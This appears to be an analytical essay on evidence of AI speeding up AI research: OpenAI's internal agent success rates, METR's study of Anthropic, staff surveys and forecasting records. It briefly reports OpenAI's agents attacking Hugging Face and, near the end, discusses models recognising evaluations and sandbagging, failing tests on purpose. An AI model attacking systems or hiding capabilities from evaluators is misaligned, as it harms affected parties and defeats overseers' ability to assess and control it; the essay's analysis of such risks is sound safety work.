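| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
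| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives the rates for broader categories as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

OpenAI explained its method in September. An AI agent reads the record of each session, judges whether the task succeeded, and leaves out unclear cases. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Unclear cases are probably more common in open-ended work, where agents tend to do worst.

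OpenAI also warns that part of the rise may come from a change in the tasks that researchers delegate. If agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks, raising the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 60% lifts the overall rate from 36% to 57%. But according to OpenAI's September data, researchers have delegated longer and higher-level work over time, which would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it is. To separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks, OpenAI could run its March model on a sample of October's tasks.

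Google published a similar chart when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Anthropic uses a different measure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

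Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such dates depend heavily on the assumed curve. A straight line through the February and August values reaches half of the work in about February 2027 and all of it in early 2028. An S-shaped curve starting from 1% reaches half in October 2026 and 90% by about February 2027.

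The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the actual speedup could be higher.

Success rates don't measure how much agents contribute to research ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports what OpenAI's researchers said about where the ideas for the company's two latest models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the staff who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that the main idea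 was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are recollections from a small number of people, but they fit the shadow evaluations, in which agents did the engineering well but had poor research judgement.

### Sixteen minutes and three hours

Naam used these company data to estimate 80% horizons for real work of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because some failures come from ambiguous requests, impossible tasks or faulty tools.

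The same set of agents could succeed at 80% of 16-minute tasks and 46% of three-hour tasks, though the first figure sounds much less impressive. Neither OpenAI nor Naam makes the following calculation, which assumes that success falls with task length along the logistic curve METR uses, and that OpenAI's two brackets behave like tasks of exactly three and six hours. The log-odds of success are 1.39 at 80% and −0.16 at 46%. Three hours is about 3.5 doublings of 16 minutes, so the log-odds fall by 0.44 with each doubling. This slope is close to the 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks. At six hours, the curve predicts 35% success, which is the rate OpenAI reported.

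The match shows that the two sides may be quoting different points on the same shallow curve, on which agents succeed half the time on tasks of about two hours and 20 minutes. It is not independent confirmation, because Naam's 16-minute figure also comes from OpenAI's data.

Naam also argues that real-world ability is improving much more slowly than forecasters predicted. A curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a rough check:

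| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at three hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at six hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% length doubled about every five months, while the 80% length hardly changed. This partly supports Naam, who found that the 80% length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied. But the last row is fragile, because it extends the curve far below the tasks used to draw it. If the March rate for six-hour tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the March value would have been six minutes and growth would have been nearly threefold. Naam's result deserves more weight because he used OpenAI's longer monthly series. Still, an optimist who quotes the doubled success rate and a sceptic who quotes the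 nearly static 80% length could both be right.

A large gap remains between performance on real work and on benchmarks. Naam compared the companies' figures with the 80% time horizons predicted from their models' capability scores. The predicted horizons were about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the company's figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. At 50% success, the gap is about 17-fold if the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks means 40 hours.

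Part of the gap probably comes from how evaluators time people. METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates are based on how long an experienced employee would take, correcting for this would shrink a 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. The rest could come from vague requests, unfinished tools and goals that change partway through, which METR's tasks mostly leave out. The internal figures are therefore the better guide for a company deciding whether to let agents work unattended. They are less useful for comparing developers, because each company's staff choose their own tasks and the company grades the results itself.

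### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the only detailed outside study of whether AI has sped up a company's output. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training, computing power, headcount and spending on agents. Anthropic withheld a little information that it considered too sensitive. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it relied on scores that Anthropic had produced.

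The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, made before Anthropic's latest internal models, was about 1.7. The ratio is about the same for Anthropic's public releases on Epoch's index. The newer models also made a lasting speedup look more likely than a single jump.

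The interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the shape of the scale. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. As with Epoch's index, the result depends partly on the choice of scale.

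The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later gain, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic also progressed slowly before late 2025, which makes its later growth look faster.

METR also considered the evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement applies to well-specified tasks, and the acceleration may be limited to work that a computer or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports this caveat.

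METR looked for anything that might stop progress from continuing or speeding up further over the next 12 months, and found no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as new information arrived, and it says it may have missed important ones. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. The finding is therefore some evidence against an early slowdown, but only weak support for forecasts of runaway acceleration.

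### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic could have sped up without help from AI, such as by hiring more researchers. METR therefore had to estimate what would have happened without AI, and nobody ran a trial to find out.

METR was confident that the acceleration hadn't come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Others said they used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure.

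If the pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would have multiplied the speed of research by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. With METR's low and high values for the overall speed-up, 1.3 and 3, the factor ranges from 1.2 to 2.1. These calculations assume that AI made no difference to the earlier pace and that the 80% is exact, although METR calls it very uncertain.

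According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. This is compatible with METR's result on training compute, because money pays for staff, data, experiments and agents as well as compute. If Anthropic tripled its spending on agents and its researchers tested three times as many ideas, it would be correct to attribute the gain either to higher spending, as an economist might, or to AI, as METR might.

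If most of the gain came from hiring and bigger budgets, it should fade when those stop growing so fast. If it came from better agents, each new model could speed up work on its successor, though the company might still have to keep spending more to run the agents. Separate figures for spending on staff, experiments and agents, and the number of ideas that reached the final model, would help distinguish the two explanations.

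Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon study, used several economic models to infer what this meant for research (Kwa 2026). All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. In a simple model where coding has a weight of one third in producing research and everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice, the output.

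The conclusion depends on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa assumed it was, and others at METR disagreed. Among the programmers Demirer and colleagues studied, most of the gain in code disappeared before release. Anthropic's researchers may convert code into results more efficiently, but we can't tell from the amount of code alone.

### Staff surveys and polls

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect than METR does. In informal Slack emoji polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

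Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, it is consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, because the slowest parts of the work limit the overall pace. For example, a researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still have to wait weeks for a training run.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey when the survey supported the opposite conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of employees who used the model. In a review published in May, METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, for several reasons:

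- The sample was too small.
- The answer options were too coarse.
- The framing of the questions needed changing.
- Earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to give accurate answers to such questions.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

In a survey of 20 people, one miscounted answer changes the result by five percentage points. Coarse answer options can hide even more. If employees can say only whether a model could replace a junior researcher, their answers won't show whether it already does half the job. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the case where AI greatly speeds up research before it can do all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field.

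METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that Anthropic privately gave METR the list of survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants and some results from its monitoring for acceleration. METR still found the survey unconvincing, even though it had more information than readers of the public report.

To get more careful answers, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. These questions make people compare alternatives instead of guessing a multiplier, but nobody had to give anything up. OpenAI would learn more by offering some teams a real choice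 between extra agents and extra computing power.

### OpenAI's own measures of progress

OpenAI's output data show much less acceleration than Anthropic's. iXBT reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index. That is about 17% faster than Epoch's public estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Twice the public pace would be about 28 points a year. The 17% difference is uncertain because the two indices cover different periods and may use different tests.

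OpenAI's agents ran 11 times as much in October as in May, and their success rate on tasks of two to four hours roughly doubled between March and October. Yet the company's models have improved only slightly faster than the public trend, which is evidence against the idea that heavy use of agents quickly doubles the pace of progress. It is weaker evidence about the future, because models take months to develop and most of the increase in agent use is too recent to have affected them.

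OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment, which the index doesn't measure, also rose, by 77% between January and September. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It placed further restrictions on its Astra models in August, and over the next week the computing power allotted to their reinforcement learning fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the restrictions mainly redirected research.

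In late November OpenAI published another output measure, the log-perplexity of its base models, which are models that have been through pretraining only. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Log-perplexity is the logarithm of perplexity.

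Unlike benchmarks, perplexity doesn't require anyone to write new tasks as models improve. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but their perplexity values are similar. The values have improved quickly since GPT-5.3, and an unreleased model does better still. This suggests that progress in pretraining has resumed, but the researcher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's measurement method may have produced the shape of the trend. OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. Companies also split text into tokens differently, so outsiders can't directly compare values between companies.

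### Evidence that Anthropic withheld

OpenAI published these values even though they give its competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic was more protective. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of forecasts and bottlenecks, and important intermediate measurements.

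Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He wrote, "I accept that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work." His argument is reasonable for training methods but less convincing for summary measures, since OpenAI has published monthly success rates without explaining how it trains its agents. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace.

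An earlier case shows that an accurate summary can still lose information. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

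METR's incentives and prior expectations also affect how far readers can trust its judgement. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. But Mowshowitz says that the team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have been looking for support for a view it already held.

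Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Readers should therefore treat METR's conclusion as one informed opinion, and shouldn't count each redacted item as a further finding in its favour. A second group of evaluators could test that opinion without publication by reading the full report in confidence and saying whether they reach the same conclusion. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the report.

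## The record of past forecasts

Outsiders can't inspect the evidence Anthropic withheld, but they can check what people on each side predicted before the public results were released. A dated forecast shows what someone's view of progress implied before they could adjust it to fit events. If people with one view repeatedly gave higher probabilities to what happened, readers have a reason to trust that view more on similar questions.

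A comparison of forecasters is fair only if they all answered the same questions at about the same time, since someone who answers later knows more. The organisers need to set the rule for deciding each outcome in advance. They also need to choose the questions beforehand and count every one, so that nobody can pick out only the predictions that make the other side look foolish.

### A 2.3% chance of a gold medal

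The best-known record comes from a tournament that met most of these conditions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, recruited 169 people to forecast AI progress, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved a gold-medal score in July 2025.

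The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 1. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955, and the experts' 8.6% scored 0.835. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

One such result isn't enough to rank forecasters, because even a good forecaster should expect an occasional surprise. Someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. If exactly one does, their average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.023, about a tenth of what someone who said 50% every time would get.

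The superforecasters were also surprised by three AI benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view. If the four outcomes were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65, which would be very strong evidence. But better language models drove all four, so anyone who underestimated those models was likely to miss every question. The combined ratio could therefore be only slightly higher than the ratio for the Olympiad alone.

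A standard formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra questions. If the errors on n questions all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as that of this many independent questions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of questions is worth more than two.

By contrast, both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

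### Todd's comparison and his own misses

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd joined it in August 2025. His comparison from October 2026 includes his own answers:

| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
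| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | Well below Todd on average | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Mostly 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Mostly 4% | Range included the outcome | 5.7% |
| Annualised AI revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier companies | $100 billion for those two by July 2026 |

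Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but his forecasts were still far too low on two tests. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027. If mathematicians accept the Navier–Stokes or Riemann proof, his Brier score on that forecast will be 0.865, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad. In a separate article from March 2025, he had described what would happen by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. By his count, about three of those descriptions were on track and three or four underestimated the pace of progress.

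Todd deserves credit for publishing his errors, but his comparison has two weaknesses. He chose which questions to discuss, and several depend on the same recent improvement in mathematics and programming. The timing also favours his conclusion. Most of the forecasts in the table are for the end of 2026, and he graded them in October. By then, the real figure could already have passed a forecast that was too low, but a forecast that was too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Todd's own revenue forecast may turn out to be too high. The forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were indeed too low, but a count in January 2027 could show more overestimates.

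Forecasters who followed AI closely did better on 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, whom the AI Digest newsletter recruited mainly from its own readers and followers. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were as follows:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
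|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These people were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks explain the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified, because it estimates that 5 to 10% of the tasks have errors and the models it ran had together solved 87% of all tasks. But OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16% of the tasks. Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is therefore too broad for benchmarks in 2025, at least among enthusiasts, though it holds for revenue. The organisers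 had given people an out-of-date starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, but tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19 billion, which was still much too low.

### What researchers expected in December 2024

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The response rate was about 10%, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably included too few researchers from the leading companies.

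Respondents estimated when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer has moved closer in each survey:

| Survey | Even chance by |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The date researchers forecast was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. The passage of time accounts for only eight years of that 27-year drop. People who take account of everything they know shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that researchers reacted too slowly to the evidence. However, the forecast moved only three times, and different people answered each time.

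The answers also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply. The two answers are hard to reconcile, since machines that could do every task could presumably also do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why they differ so much. Neither date is a reliable prediction, and quoting only one can mislead readers about how soon researchers expect such machines.

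Respondents also typically expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the 2023 survey had put this 27 years away, or around 2050. Researchers had become slightly less optimistic, under two years before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. LEAP's experts did better, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem by 2040 or substantially help solve it (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The squared error of that forecast would be only 0.16, but this score doesn't show that the event came some 14 years before the deadline.

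Researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey's forecasts for the 32 milestones with events up to 2022 and concluded that, overall, they had been "just right".

### AI 2027, graded by the people who wrote it

*AI 2027* is harder to score because it is a story and doesn't give a probability for each event. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51, so the change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

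The 65% figure depends on how the group averaged its results. Averages across categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the group gave each category equal weight. That was reasonable, and it made the scenario look less accurate.

The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted $18 billion in revenue for OpenAI, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, because an error in that curve made it show much faster progress than the model predicted.

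*AI 2027* forecast that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. This is close to the best available estimate, since METR's judgements about Anthropic imply a factor of about 1.7, with a range from 1.2 to 2.1. The group later estimated that progress was at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, which fits Todd's view that the scenario was one of the most accurate forecasts.

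The group itself has been less consistent about dates. During 2025 it repeatedly pushed back its forecast for powerful AI, and in early 2026 one leading member, Daniel Kokotajlo, forecast full automation of coding in 2029. By November 2026 the group had changed direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites its new update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but a fair record has to score every version. Otherwise, a group that has named several dates can later point to whichever was right.

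Hindsight creates a similar problem when we judge individual forecasters. Williams notes that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, covering the years to 2026, has held up surprisingly well. This is impressive, but people talk about the scenario now because it did well. Many others wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and people rarely reread the forecasts that turned out wrong.

### Missed dates and vague claims

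Company leaders have often named dates that were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. Five had been settled by September 2026, and four of those had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton: AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk: AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
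- Sam Altman of OpenAI: AI agents join the workforce in 2025.

Only the Olympiad medal prediction came true. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be bold, so the 20% success rate doesn't show how often company leaders are right overall.

Todd judges them less harshly. He thinks someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The two verdicts are compatible, because the site counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure, while Todd treats it as a small error. For a government preparing for a new capability, how late the prediction comes true matters more than whether it missed its deadline.

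The site counts Altman's prediction as a failure. *AI 2027* made a similar prediction, that AI systems in 2025 would work more like employees, and the AI Futures Project judged it fairly accurate. Both grades are defensible because there is no agreed test of what counts as joining the workforce, so neither is very useful as evidence.

Sceptics should face the same rules. A prediction that deep learning is about to "hit a wall" can't be scored without a measure and a date. Gary Marcus was clearer when he dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, and later events have counted against his view, but he gave no probability, so nobody can calculate a score. The writer Jessica Taylor guessed in 2023 that by 2025 AI would probably still fail some word puzzle similar to one she had specified. She could have kept looking for a puzzle that it failed, but *2025 in AI predictions* records that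 she marked herself wrong and wrote that she had underestimated progress.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute drew attention to a podcast on which the election forecaster Nate Silver said AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. By July 2026 the institute's own analysis suggested that AI had matched the best human forecasters, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, for the first time.

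The claim of equality is still in dispute. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined questions for which the institute had given forecasters the current prediction-market price. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, none had clearly beaten that price, so an AI could do well on these questions largely by copying it. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best AI systems, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals individually beat every AI. Even if AI hasn't fully caught up, it came very close within a year, and Silver's range doesn't begin until 2035.

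### From test scores to superintelligence

These records favour people who expected rapid progress on tests of mathematics and programming, but they are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term catastrophe were all close to zero. Among the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, those who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. Someone who thinks the tests leave out most of what matters can predict scores well and still expect superintelligence to take decades.

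LEAP's experts, who mostly expect much slower change than company leaders do, should therefore revise their views only in part. A high FrontierMath score removes the basis for forecasts of slow change that assumed AI would struggle with hard mathematics, but it is little evidence against forecasts that assumed experiments, regulation and reorganisation take time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, points out that the field has too few settled forecasts to show whose probabilities are reliable.

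The record of economic forecasts is mixed. Forecasters badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, but most of them, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on total output or employment by now. This result doesn't favour sceptics over optimists who predicted the same thing. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters in an earlier contest had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Underestimating AI's capabilities evidently doesn't lead people to underestimate its effects.

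A more direct question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour. If he doesn't, it will be only 0.99 / 0.91, or about 1.09, in the superforecasters' favour, so another four years without AGI would be almost no evidence of which group had the better view.

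## What capability evidence shows about safety

Governments and companies have to decide whether a model is safe to release long before anyone can settle forecasts of AI progress. They rely heavily on capability tests, but a low success rate doesn't show that a model is harmless. An employer cares how often an AI agent succeeds because someone has to deal with its failures, while an attacker can ignore them and may need only one success.

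### Attackers can retry

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Few companies would let such an agent run their network, but a criminal who used it to try to break into one five times would usually succeed.

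The formula is wrong when attempts fail for the same reason. Suppose a model can always break into 30% of networks and never into the others. Its average success rate is 30%, but five attempts on a randomly chosen network also have only a 30% chance of getting in, because retrying never changes the outcome. This helps a company that an attacker has singled out, but it does little for companies as a group, because a criminal willing to rob any of them can move on to the next.

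Detection also limits retries. If each failed attempt has a 50% chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out, an attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt succeeds within five attempts about 46% of the time. If the defenders notice every failure, the figure falls to 30%. Computer attacks are also easier to repeat than biology experiments, where a failed attempt can waste weeks of laboratory work. A low success rate among novices over eight weeks, as in the virus-building trial, is therefore more reassuring than the same rate in hacking.

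### Showing that a system can't do something

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all ten runs of a test. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs this is about 26%. A model with that success rate would give an attacker with five independent tries a 78% chance. Ruling out lower rates takes many more runs. The last column below uses $168 per run, the median cost for one model in a recent test of hacking ability:

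| Runs, all failures | Highest compatible success rate | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $1,680 |
| 60 | 5% | About $10,000 |
| 299 | 1% | About $50,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | About $500,000 |

In a long attack, a small improvement at each step can turn apparent inability into a serious threat. A model with a 90% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack completes the whole attack only about 3% of the time, so ten runs will usually all fail. If the chance per step rises to 96%, the model completes the attack 27% of the time. Evaluators should therefore record how far each run got as well as whether it finished.

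These bounds also assume that the model performed as well as it could, which may be false if elicitation was weak. In some of its shorter hacking tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed models 2.5 million tokens per task. In a harder test this autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically used 73 million tokens per run and succeeded every time. With the lower limit, AISI would probably have recorded repeated failures.

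Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to correct for. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that recognises a test might behave more cautiously than it would elsewhere. It might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating the test does not help with this, because even after 299 failures the results would not show whether the model was unable to do the task or failing deliberately.

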